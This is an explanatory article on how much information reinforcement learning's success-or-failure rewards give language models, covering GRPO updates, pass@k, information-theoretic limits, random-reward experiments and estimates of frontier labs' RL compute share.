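# Whether reinforcement learning gives language models enough information to learn new algorithms

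## How reward training works and what would count as a new algorithm

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first pretrain it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Many then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers disagree about what this later stage can teach. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that reinforcement learning led to self-reflection and verification, which the developers did not explicitly teach. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the base model could already reason this way, in part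 because it overtakes the trained model when both get many attempts at each problem. (The base model is the model before the reinforcement learning in question, whether it was only pretrained or also fine-tuned.) Another reason for doubt is that an attempt may run to thousands of tokens but earn only one success-or-failure score, which *LoRA Without Regret*, a Thinking Machines article on efficient fine-tuning, counts as about one bit of information. Whether so little information can teach a network a new algorithm depends on how training uses the score to change the weights, and on what counts as new.

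### Next-token training

At every position in a training text the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability that it assigned to the token which actually came next. In base 2, a probability of one half costs 1 bit, a quarter costs 2 bits, and certainty costs nothing. Over a text of T tokens the loss is the average:

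L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training computes the gradient of this loss, the rate at which the loss changes with each of the network's weights, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. If the text contains "17 × 24 = 408" and the model predicted 418, the correction applies to the exact token the model got wrong and specifies the right one out of a vocabulary of many thousands. A page of a thousand tokens provides a thousand such corrections.

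### One step of reward training

Reward training scores the model's output instead of giving it text to copy. In earlier practice, the score came from a second neural network, called the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open recipe for training models after pretraining, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that replaces the reward model with a checking program. The program compares the final answer with the known one or runs unit tests on code. This kind of score is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the end result.

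Suppose a model is trained on the prompt "What is 17 × 24?" with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes eight answers, which differ because it draws each token at random according to its own probabilities. Each complete attempt, from prompt to final answer, is called an episode or, in much of the literature, a rollout. The checker gives 1 to every answer that ends in 408 and 0 to the rest. If three succeed, the group's mean score is 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting the mean from each score leaves 0.625 for each correct answer and −0.375 for each wrong one. This difference is the advantage, which measures how much better an episode went than expected. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) gives the general rule that when k of R answers succeed,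 each correct answer has an advantage of 1 − k/R and each wrong one −k/R, so the advantages sum to zero over the group.

Then comes the update. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per token. GRPO multiplies that entire sum by the answer's advantage:

g = (1/8) · Σᵢ Aᵢ · Σₜ ∇ log p(token t of answer i | prompt and earlier tokens)

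Here Aᵢ is the advantage of answer i, and ∇ log p is the direction to move the weights to make the token more likely. A step along g raises the probability of above-average answers and lowers that of the others. Methods that work this way are called policy gradient methods, where the "policy" is the model's rule for choosing its next token. *DeepSeekMath* fits supervised next-token training into the same formula, with a multiplier of 1 on every token. Reward training is nearly the same, except that the model trains on its own output and the multiplier can be negative.

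Subtracting the mean reduces the noise in the estimate without changing its average direction, and Mishra and colleagues go through the standard proof of this. Strictly, each answer also counts towards its own group's mean, but the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this only rescales the update by a constant (7/8 for a group of eight).

The formula applies the same multiplier to every step in an answer, whether or not the step helped. Suppose one of the wrong answers computes 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 78, and a total of 418. The first product is right, but training applies the same −0.375 to it as to the mistake that follows. Useful steps can still become more likely, because the group contains both successes and failures. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) work this out in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* for any feature that an answer may or may not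 contain. Suppose splitting 24 into 20 + 4 occurs in all three correct answers and in two of the five wrong ones. Its multipliers add up to 3 × 0.625 − 2 × 0.375 = 1.125, so it becomes more likely. For an opening phrase common to all eight answers, the multipliers add up to 3 × 0.625 − 5 × 0.375 = 0, so its probability stays the same. One group gives only a noisy estimate. A useless remark that happened to appear in two correct answers would also become more likely, and it takes many groups to average out such coincidences.

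If all eight answers are right, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. If all eight are wrong, the mean is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. In both cases the reward doesn't change the model's weights, although some versions of GRPO add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which still applies. The model has little left to learn from a prompt it always solves. But a prompt it never solves may be exactly where it lacks a procedure, and reward training can't help there until some answer succeeds by chance. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong that filters out both kinds of prompt and keeps sampling until every group in the batch has both right and wrong answers. This avoids empty updates but doesn't help the model solve the prompts it always fails.

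Two further details of GRPO matter for rare behaviour. The original version divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which gives more weight to groups where nearly all answers succeed or nearly all fail. With three successes in eight, the division raises a successful answer's advantage from 0.625 to about 1.29; with a single success, it raises it from 0.875 to about 2.65. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this as a difficulty bias, and its corrected version drops the division, as the worked example above does. GRPO also uses clipping, which stops the formula from pushing a token's probability higher once it has grown by a set factor, commonly 1.2, since the model wrote the answers. *DAPO* points out that this limit affects tokens unevenly. A token at 90% can rise all the way to 100%, while a token at 1% can reach only about 1.2% before the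 next round of sampling.

### Pass rate and pass@k

How soon a first success turns up depends on the pass rate, the probability p that one attempt at a task succeeds. Its companion is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds or, over a set of problems, the share that the model solves at least once in k attempts. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so:

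pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 1% and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. If training samples attempts at the same problem in groups of eight, only about 8% of the groups will contain both correct and incorrect answers, and the reward produces a gradient only in those groups.

In practice nobody knows p, so Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, draw n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c successes and compute 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k). Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of selections of k attempts that contain no success. The paper shows that substituting the observed rate c/n for p in the simpler formula gives a biased estimate.

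Two models with the same average pass rate can differ widely in coverage, the set of problems that a model can solve within a stated number of attempts. For example, on a set of a hundred problems, a model that has a 1% pass rate on every problem and a model that always solves one problem but never the others both score 1% at pass@1. With 256 attempts at each problem, the first model solves about 92 problems and the second still solves one. Coverage can therefore shrink while the average pass rate rises.

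Pass@k can also be misleading when k is very large. A language model normally gives every string of tokens some probability above zero, so its pass@k approaches 100% as k grows without limit. Yue and colleagues concede that even tokens drawn uniformly at random would eventually produce a correct solution. Saying that the base model could already solve a problem is therefore meaningful only with a stated number of attempts, such as 256, 1,024, or whatever a laboratory could plausibly pay for. A correct answer also doesn't guarantee a correct procedure. In mathematics, faulty reasoning sometimes produces the right number, and this becomes more likely with more attempts, which is why Yue and colleagues read some of the solutions by hand. A faulty program is much less likely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

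### Three senses of "new"

Euclid's algorithm is a convenient test case. To find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, it divides the larger number by the smaller and keeps the remainder, 147. It then divides 462 by 147, which leaves 21, and 147 by 21, which leaves 0, so the answer is 21. Suppose a base model does not reliably find greatest common divisors, but after reward training it does so by Euclid's method. Training could have produced this change in quite different ways.

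The base model may have already used Euclid's algorithm occasionally, say once in 200 attempts, while usually listing factors and losing track. If so, reward training made a rare procedure common, which is called sharpening. We can detect sharpening by sampling the base model several hundred times and checking whether any of the successful attempts use Euclid's algorithm.

Alternatively, the base model may have been able to do every step (dividing with remainder, replacing a pair of numbers by a smaller pair, checking for zero) without combining them into the loop. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) calls such reusable primitives "skills". If a run takes ten moves, and the base model can carry out each of them on request but chooses the right one unprompted only one time in ten, the probability of a complete run is one in ten billion,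 because the probabilities multiply. Evidence for recombination must therefore show both that the base model succeeds at each step when the prompt asks for that step alone and that it does not produce the whole procedure within the stated number of attempts.

The base model may also be unable to find a remainder at all, even when prompted for nothing else and given the same large number of attempts. If the trained model can find one, training has supplied a new step as well as the plan that uses it. This is probably the hardest change for training with an outcome reward to produce, because the step has to occur in some episode before any reward can strengthen it.

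Whether a model has learned a new step or only recombined known ones depends on how large a step is taken to be. If each token is a step, nothing a model writes contains a new one, because it could already produce every token. If a whole procedure is a step, every unfamiliar procedure is new. It would be sensible to list the steps in advance and test the base model on each. A new combination of known steps can still be a new algorithm. Otherwise no computer program could contain one, since every program recombines a small set of machine instructions. Euclid's algorithm, for example, can be built from repeated subtraction, but it is still regarded as an algorithm in its own right.

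Here, a new algorithm means a procedure that works on unseen instances and that the base model does not carry out within a stated, practical number of attempts. Recombination and new steps meet this definition, but sharpening does not. Requiring the procedure to work on unseen instances excludes a model that has only memorised the answer for 1071 and 462. The line between sharpening and a new algorithm is still a matter of degree and depends on how many attempts are allowed. A procedure that the base model runs once in 200 attempts will usually not appear in 16 samples but will almost certainly appear in 1,024.

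Other schemes draw different distinctions. *OMEGA* (2025), a mathematics benchmark, distinguishes exploratory generalization (solving harder instances of a known kind of problem), compositional generalization (combining several learned strategies) and transformative generalization (shifting to a novel kind of solution). *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) builds on Margaret Boden's similar division of human creativity into combinational, exploratory and transformational. These categories are useful for choosing test problems, but they classify the task or the search, and the base model may already find the "transformative" solution to a problem once in 200 attempts.

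Showing that a base model cannot do a task is harder than showing that it can. Zero successes in 1,024 independent attempts show only, at 95% confidence, that the pass rate is below roughly 0.3%. The failures may also be due to the prompt, since a base model that fails on a bare question can sometimes do the task after a couple of worked examples. Abdulsalam and colleagues note that with an ordinary pretrained model, it is usually unclear whether a behaviour was absent, merely improbable or already in the pretraining data. Some researchers instead measure how probable the trained model's transcript is under the base model. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) does this token by token, with separate figures for an agent's search queries and its reasoning. A low average surprise per token suggests familiar material, but it cannot establish whether the base model already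 had the ability. At half a bit per token, a 400-token transcript has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ in that exact wording, but the same procedure may have countless other wordings whose combined probability nobody can calculate.

### Procedures for learning within an episode

Some procedures are themselves ways of learning. The weights stay fixed during an episode, but the model may use feedback in its context to adapt to the task. Suppose the task is to find a hidden whole number between 1 and 1,000, with a reply of "higher" or "lower" after each guess and a reward only for finding it within ten guesses. Halving the remaining range always succeeds. Reward training can put this halving rule into the weights. The hidden number changes from episode to episode, so the model has to work it out from the replies and doesn't need to keep it afterward. Each reply provides up to one bit of information for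 use within the episode, while the final reward is used to update the weights. The number of bits in the reward therefore doesn't limit how much a model can learn within an episode.

A similar process needs no outside replies. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a model that reflects on its work and tries alternative approaches within a single response. The model has to supply its own feedback, which can help or mislead it depending on whether its checks are correct.

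A learning procedure can be new in any of the senses above. Language models already adapt to examples in their prompts before reward training, so sharpening is the natural first guess. A high score alone does not show that a trained model has a learning procedure, because the model may have memorised good answers to its training tasks. Better evidence would be that its results improve during an episode on tasks that were not in training, and get worse when the experimenter withholds the replies or substitutes random ones. The procedure would count as new only if the base model, given the same replies and the agreed number of attempts, did not adapt in the same way.

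## How much information a success-or-failure reward carries

A score of 1 or 0 carries a full bit only if success and failure were equally likely beforehand. The information in an event is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, the same formula as the next-token loss, so unlikely events carry more information than expected ones. When a model solves a problem with pass rate p, a success provides −log₂ p bits and a failure provides −log₂(1 − p). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average for one scored attempt, known as the binary entropy:

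H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 1%, a success provides 6.64 bits, while a failure provides only about 0.0145 bits because it was the likely result anyway. The average is 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.081 bits per attempt. A training method can extract at most this much from the score.

If only one answer is correct and the model would have given it with probability p, showing the model that answer provides −log₂ p bits every time, unlike a success-or-failure reward.

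| Pass rate | Average bits from one scored attempt | Bits from one shown answer | Scored attempts equal to one shown answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.081 | 0.014 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.081 | 6.6 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 10 | 874 |

Above a pass rate of 50%, scoring a model's attempt gives it more information than showing it a correct answer. A model that is nearly always right gains little from seeing an answer it would have given anyway, while scoring its attempts occasionally reveals a mistake. At very low pass rates the score carries almost no information, and at zero it carries none. *Policy Information Capacity* (Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar idea to measure task difficulty, based on how much an episode's total reward reveals about the parameters of the policy that produced it.

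The figures for shown answers need an extra assumption when a problem has many correct solutions. *sft v rl* (2025), a blog post with proofs for a toy model, assumes that M possible answers look equally likely in advance, that a fraction p of them are correct, and that a teacher picks one of the correct ones at random. A learner who doesn't know which answers are correct has M candidates for the teacher's example, while one who does know has only pM. The example therefore gives log₂ M − log₂(pM) bits of information about which answers are correct, which is again −log₂ p. A full written solution contains many more bits, but most of them concern its exact wording.

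### From the score to the weights

A policy gradient has one entry for every weight in the network, so it may seem odd that it could carry only one bit. Thinking Machines gives a short proof, in an article whose lead author is John Schulman. Let R be the reward function, the rule that decides which answers score, and treat it as unknown. An update from one episode is G = S · A, where A is the advantage and S is the gradient of the transcript's log-probability. The model wrote the transcript without access to R, so S reveals nothing about R beyond what earlier training had already provided. Only A depends on R. The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that no calculation on a message can increase what the message reveals about its source. Hence:

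I(G; R | history) ≤ I(A; R | S, history) ≤ H(A)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, and H(A) is the entropy of the advantage. If the advantage can take B values, its entropy is at most log₂ B, regardless of network size or transcript length. The blog post *sft v rl* reports that Dimitris Papailiopoulos and Aryaman Arora debated whether the length of the gradient vector matters, and the post replies with the same reasoning. The transcript determines which weights an update can move, and the score determines only the sign and size of the movement.

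In the entropy argument, B must be the number of values the advantage can take, which depends on the group size when the method compares scores within a group. In a group of eight with the mean subtracted, one answer's advantage can take 15 values, which would allow 3.9 bits. But all eight advantages come from eight scores of 0 or 1, so together they carry at most 8 bits, or one per episode. *Why is LoRA Effective in RL Fine-tuning?* (Lu, 2025) summarises Yingru Li's *Information Bandwidth in Reinforcement Learning*, which also arrives at log₂ B for a single advantage per episode, but Lu describes B as the batch size.

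Even one bit per episode is often an overestimate, because several attempts at the same problem can reach the same answer. Suppose a model attempts 17 × 24 eight times and answers 408 three times, 418 three times and 398 twice. Since only one number is correct, there are four possible reward patterns, one for each answer being correct and one for none being correct. The eight attempts therefore carry at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits. *sft v rl* proves that, in general, a group of attempts with M distinct final answers carries at most log₂(M + 1) bits.

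These proofs all rely on the fact that a variable with two values carries at most one bit, but they differ in what that bit is about. Thinking Machines treats it as information about the reward function. *STRIDE* (2026), which proposes giving models step-by-step feedback in words, treats it as information about the correct logical steps. It points out that transcripts with entirely different mistakes receive the same 0, so the score does not show where each went wrong.

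The independence of S and R is the easiest step to break in the Thinking Machines proof. It holds when a model answers a mathematics question with no outside help. But if an agent runs a program during an episode and receives an error message, the transcript contains information about the task that did not come from the model. S is then no longer independent of R, and the proof fails as written.

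Developers commonly mask such text, which means leaving its tokens out of the loss so that the model isn't trained to predict them. (RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* lists wrong masking among the hardest bugs in this kind of training.) The error message still affects the gradient, because the model chose its later tokens with the message in view. But the advantage multiplies the gradient term for each of those tokens, so masked text changes the weights only as context for behaviour that the reward strengthens or weakens. If an agent reads a useful manual and every attempt in its group fails anyway, the reward does not train it to retain anything from the manual.

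Thinking Machines acknowledges that its count may apply only to policy gradients, since model-based reinforcement learning also trains the agent to predict what it will observe and could extract much more information from each episode. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021), a tutorial on efficient agents, likewise ties data efficiency to what information an agent seeks and retains.

### Information per token and per unit of compute

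Thinking Machines calculates a total of 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes, for a training run on the MATH dataset with about 10,000 problems and 32 attempts at each. It also does this calculation for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a DeepSeek model trained by reinforcement learning directly after pretraining. That run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of 5.3 million episodes and at most 5.3 million bits. This is smaller than the number of weights in a small adapter, an add-on set of trainable numbers. Language-model datasets typically have a loss of about one bit per token. Because an episode has thousands of tokens, a model absorbs roughly a thousand times less information per token from reinforcement learning than from supervised training.

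*sft v rl* recounts an objection to this comparison from the machine-learning researcher Ahmad Beirami. He argues that a correct example provides −log₂ p bits, regardless of the length of the text, and that a scored attempt provides at most one. Thinking Machines counts the bits needed to reproduce a text, while Beirami counts those that help to identify a successful answer. Thinking Machines says that the loss overstates how much a model must store to generalize, because it measures what memorizing the text word for word would require. Beirami's count is closer to what matters for learning an algorithm. By that count, supervised training still provides more information when successes are rare, but by much less than a factor of a thousand in most cases.

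The philosopher Toby Ord calculates a larger gap per token in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025). Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits without any information about language, and about 11 with token frequencies. Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of pretraining, when context makes the next token fairly predictable. As a check, he assumes GPT-4 has 10¹² weights that could hold 3 × 10¹³ bits, divides by 10¹³ training tokens, and again gets 3. The agreement may be a coincidence, since Thinking Machines cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per weight, and at that rate the same division gives 0.2 bits per token.

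For reinforcement learning, Ord uses the example of DeepSeek-R1, which generated about 12,000 tokens per task on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. A version from May 2025 used about 23,000. At one bit per task, both provide less than 0.0001 bits per token. Agents use many more tokens. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, allowed OpenAI's o3 model about 16 million tokens per task, including input, and Ord guesses that a million output tokens would be reasonable. Training on tasks of that length would provide less than one bit per million generated tokens.

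These estimates are rough because laboratories do not usually publish the lengths of their training episodes. Even if each pretraining token provided 0.2 bits instead of 3, pretraining would provide at least 2,000 times as much information per token as reinforcement learning with episodes of 10,000 tokens, and at least 200,000 times as much with episodes of a million.

In his Oxford AIGI essay, Ord treats the figures as upper limits that neither kind of training necessarily reaches, and he does not claim that a model's abilities must differ in the same proportion. He adds in a footnote that a success-or-failure task provides a full bit only at a 50% pass rate. He also accepts that some bits are worth more than others. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board has little value. He acknowledges that such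 considerations could greatly weaken the argument.

Another way to make the comparison is by compute, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training):

bits per FLOP = samples per FLOP × bits per sample

Long episodes reduce the number of samples a given amount of compute can produce, and low pass rates reduce the bits in each sample. An untrained model that must produce one particular token out of 100,000 has a pass rate of 1 in 100,000, so a scored guess carries about 0.00018 bits on average, compared with 16.6 bits for being shown the token. Scaling laws, the observed regularities between compute and performance, suggest that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes a similar amount of compute. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 would then take four stages that use similar amounts of compute. A scored attempt carries less than half a bit throughout,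 and less than a tenth of a bit in the first three stages.

Noise adds to the difficulty, because a rare success, when it finally appears, causes a large update that reinforces the transcript's useless steps too.

Some people conclude from this calculation that reward training can only elicit abilities the base model already has. They reason that training gets too little information to make progress when the pass rate is very low, so any ability it visibly improves must have started with a reasonable pass rate.

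The conclusion is too strong. The calculation shows how much it takes to learn from a task at its current pass rate, but training on an easier task may raise that rate if the two share steps. Self-play in board games also avoids low pass rates, because a program faces an opponent of about its own strength and wins around half its games. Each result therefore carries nearly a full bit. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used self-play to learn strategies that went beyond its human examples, though this took a lot of compute for its time. The argument for elicitation is much more convincing for a fixed set of hard problems with no easier ones leading up to them.

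Episodes also tend to grow longer during training, which reduces the yield further. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, the total number of tokens grows with the square of the steps, and a hundred times as much compute produces only ten times as many scores. In another essay, *how well does rl scale*, Ord says that the poor returns he estimates for reinforcement-learning compute fit with its information inefficiency. A fixed penalty per token would multiply the compute needed for every improvement by the same factor, but it would not make returns diminish faster. Longer episodes could explain some of that faster decline.

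### Richer rewards, rare successes and filtered data

A reward can have more than two possible values. If a program must pass ten unit tests, the number of tests passed has eleven possible values and can carry up to log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. Reporting each test separately allows up to 10 bits. Ord notes that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could carry at most 32 bits, but he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

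Feedback on individual tokens could carry much more information. *sft v rl* reports an objection from the AI researcher Susan Zhang, who pointed out that the limit of about one bit comes from scoring only the whole sequence and is not inherent in reinforcement learning. The post proves that marking each of T tokens right or wrong can provide up to T bits. It also shows that this limit can be reached when every target token is the result of a fair coin toss. The marks then reveal the entire target sequence, because each wrong guess identifies the other option.

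According to Lu, Li's analysis raises the limit from log₂ B to H(r), the entropy of the rewards, when a method calculates a separate advantage for each step. But if the only reward is a 0 or 1 at the end, H(r) is at most one bit. Better credit assignment, which means working out which steps deserve credit for a result, can help training use that bit more effectively but cannot add information to the reward.

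Process rewards score intermediate steps to give the model more information than a single success-or-failure reward. *Learning to Think* (2025) divides a response into stages and rewards each one for its estimated information gain in the model's parameters. This requires no extra annotation, so the information in the scores must come from the existing supervision and the model's own calculations. *STRIDE* proposes language feedback, which can carry much more information because a sentence can identify the faulty step and explain the fault. But a mistaken criticism contains as many bits as a correct one, so the benefit depends on how reliable the critic is. DeepSeek found useful step-level rewards hard to build when it developed R1. Denser rewards are therefore a sound solution in theory, but much of the difficulty shifts to producing them.

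H(p) already includes the extra information that rare successes carry. *sft v rl* reports another objection, from Rishabh Agarwal, that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change the weights more than confirming a one-in-ten solution. The individual success does carry more information, about 20 bits against 3.3. But a million attempts at the one-in-a-million pass rate provide only about 21 bits on average, with 20 from the one expected success and 1.4 from all the failures combined.

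GRPO's multiplier does not fully reflect this difference either. The only success in a group of eight gets the same advantage whether the true pass rate is one in eight or one in a million. The rarity of the behaviour can still affect the update through the probabilities of its tokens.

Training on filtered successes might appear to escape the limit altogether. In rejection fine-tuning, developers sample many attempts, keep the successful ones and train on them by next-token prediction. A successful transcript of 4,000 tokens then provides 4,000 corrections, and none of them depends on a numerical reward. But the model wrote those tokens itself. If it trained on all of its own attempts without selection, the average gradient would be zero:

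Σ p(y) · ∇ log p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all possible transcripts y always add up to 1, so their sum has zero gradient. Without discarding failures, individual updates would move the weights at random, with no average direction. Any average direction comes from discarding the failures, which the score identifies. *Iterative RandOpt*, a comparison of ways to search for better models, makes the same connection starting from distillation, in which a teacher model supplies a loss on every token. It notes that distillation reduces to a policy gradient on successful attempts when a 0-or-1 checker replaces the teacher.

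Filtering therefore provides at most about one bit of information per sampled attempt, as *sft v rl* also concludes. If the transcripts instead come from a person or a stronger model, their tokens can contain steps that the learner would almost never have produced, and that person or model has already done the work of finding them.

### Large gains from few bits

Reward training often improves scores sharply within a few hundred steps, and sometimes within ten. At DeepSeek-R1-Zero's batch size, ten steps contain 5,120 episodes, so their rewards carry at most 5,120 bits, less than a kilobyte. Such rapid gains would be hard to explain if only the amount of information mattered.

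One explanation is that the few bits in a reward are about the right objective. Next-token training penalizes an unexpected synonym as heavily as an equally unexpected digit, though only the digit may decide whether the answer is correct. Most of its corrections are therefore irrelevant to the task. A reward depends only on success, so its signal-to-noise ratio is much higher. On this account, a small change targeted at the task is enough when the base model already has most of what the task requires. Learning a language from scratch would still take far more bits than rewards can provide.

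The explanation is plausible but speculative, and the main evidence for it is how quickly scores rise. Its supporters also point out that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own successes tends to do worse than policy gradients, even though fine-tuning has a loss on every token. But policy gradients also learn from the failures that this fine-tuning discards, which could explain some of the difference. The reward is also noisy, because it gives the same multiplier to useful and useless steps.

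To reconcile the shortage of information with the success of reasoning models, Ord also suggests, in the Oxford AIGI essay, that the shortage limits the breadth of what a model learns more than its depth. DeepMind's reinforcement-learning agents became far better than people at individual Atari games and at Go, but training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. He expects reward training to keep producing strong results on the tasks that laboratories choose, with fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. This remains a hypothesis, and it allows for rewards teaching a model something new, as they did with the game-playing agents.

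*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence that a score can rise without information from the reward. The researchers trained saved versions of OLMo-2, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on synthetic arithmetic problems with random rewards. They prove that such a reward carries zero bits about which answers are correct, because replacing the answer checker with any other would leave the distribution of training runs unchanged.

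One version came from early in mid-training, a stage of next-token training on selected, task-like data after general pretraining. It started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 percentage points over eight runs, four of which finished between 59% and 77.5%. Choosing the best of the eight runs afterwards would add at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits, and the average gain doesn't depend on that choice. But results varied widely across twelve mid-training versions, from an average loss of 11.8 points to this gain of 26.8, and only three versions gained more than 10 points on average.

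In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a later mid-training version's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Neither the rewards nor the meaningless questions could have taught it arithmetic, so the improvement must have drawn on what was already in its weights. The mechanism is unclear, and Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may simply have learned to produce its answers more reliably.

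They also question what it means to count bits about an answer. An arithmetic question already determines its answer, so for an ideal reasoner "408" adds no information to "17 × 24". A language model, however, may lack a way to compute the answer. Training can make information that is already present easier for the network to use, and counting the bits in the reward does not measure that change.

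The content of the reward still matters. A version of OLMo-2 from late in pretraining started at 2.5% accuracy on the same arithmetic problems. Random rewards raised its accuracy by 4.3 points on average, while correct rewards raised it by 79.5.

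## How much frontier training compute goes to reinforcement learning

A developer can make up for getting little information from each episode by running more episodes, so the total information from rewards depends on how much compute goes into running them. The leading closed laboratories publish little about this, and most figures for their models are inferences or guesses. Better evidence comes from DeepSeek and from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and trains coding models for it.

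### FLOP, GPU-hours and dollars

"Compute" can mean the arithmetic in a training run (FLOP), the time its chips spend on it (GPU-hours) or the bill. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an article from the research organisation Epoch AI, convert one into another:

GPU-hours = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

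Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. Denain and Wu assume 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and 0.05 to 0.20 for reinforcement learning, which consists largely of generating text and uses the hardware less efficiently.

Suppose the two stages each take half of a model's FLOP, with a utilisation of 0.10 for reinforcement learning and 0.25 for the other stage. Reinforcement learning then occupies the chips for 2.5 times as long and takes 71% of the GPU-hours. If the stages split the GPU-hours equally, reinforcement learning accounts for 29% of the FLOP. Across the full assumed ranges of utilisation, reinforcement learning with half the FLOP could take from 43% to 88% of the GPU-hours. The article's appendix gives a lower utilisation range for reinforcement learning, 0.01 to 0.10, which would raise its share of GPU-hours. Dollar shares match GPU-hour shares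 if every GPU-hour costs the same, but a developer who generates attempts on cheaper chips would report a smaller share for reinforcement learning in dollars.

Nearly all published figures for reinforcement learning's share of compute are for the final training run, which is a small part of what a laboratory spends on research and development. Denain and Wu put final runs at 9.6% of research and development compute spending for OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% for the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, which makes the GLM models. The rest goes to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Some of those experiments also use reinforcement learning, so its share of a laboratory's whole compute budget could differ considerably from its share of a final run.

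Many sources also report "post-training", which covers everything after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning. A post-training figure is therefore an upper limit for reinforcement learning.

### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

| Model | Released | Later training relative to pretraining | Unit | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | September 2024 | about 1% | cost | guessed |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2%, all post-training | GPU-hours | disclosed |
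| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | GPU-hours | disclosed |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | about 10% | cost | guessed |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 100% | not stated | inferred from a chart |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | somewhat below 100% | not stated | guessed |
| Cursor Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | over 100%, all post-training | not stated | disclosed without amounts |
| Cursor Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | over 500%, all of Cursor's own training | not stated | second-hand reading of a chart |

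The o1 and o3 figures come from Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the November 2025 paper version of his essay. He supposes that reinforcement learning used 1% as much compute as pretraining for o1 and, after a tenfold increase, 10% as much for o3. OpenAI's charts give some support for the tenfold increase but none for the starting level. Ord uses the two figures to illustrate how little the increase added to total training compute.

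The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips for pretraining, 119,000 for extending the context length and 5,000 for post-training. Part of that post-training transferred reasoning ability from DeepSeek's R1 models, but the report's cost table doesn't include the training of those models. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that R1-Zero used 100,000 H800 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of pretraining compute. That percentage is a ratio of GPU-hours (100,000 / 2,664,000). If utilisation were 0.10 for reinforcement learning and 0.25 for pretraining, the ratio in FLOP would be about 1.5%.

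The claim that reinforcement learning had caught up with pretraining dates from July 2025, when xAI's launch video for Grok 4 showed a chart with bars of about the same size for the two, but no numbers. If the bars represent GPU-hours, reinforcement learning probably accounted for well under half of the FLOP. Khatri and colleagues describe the increase in reinforcement learning compute from Grok 3 to Grok 4 as similar to the one from o1 to o3, which was more than tenfold.

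Two months later, Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argued that OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. According to the article, most language models had until recently received about 100 times as much pretraining as post-training. In its illustrative example, a model that needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of older post-training could be matched with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training that used the methods behind reasoning models. Post-training would then rise from 1% to 10% of the pretraining cost because spending on pretraining fell, not because spending on post-training grew. The article doesn't give the split for GPT-5.

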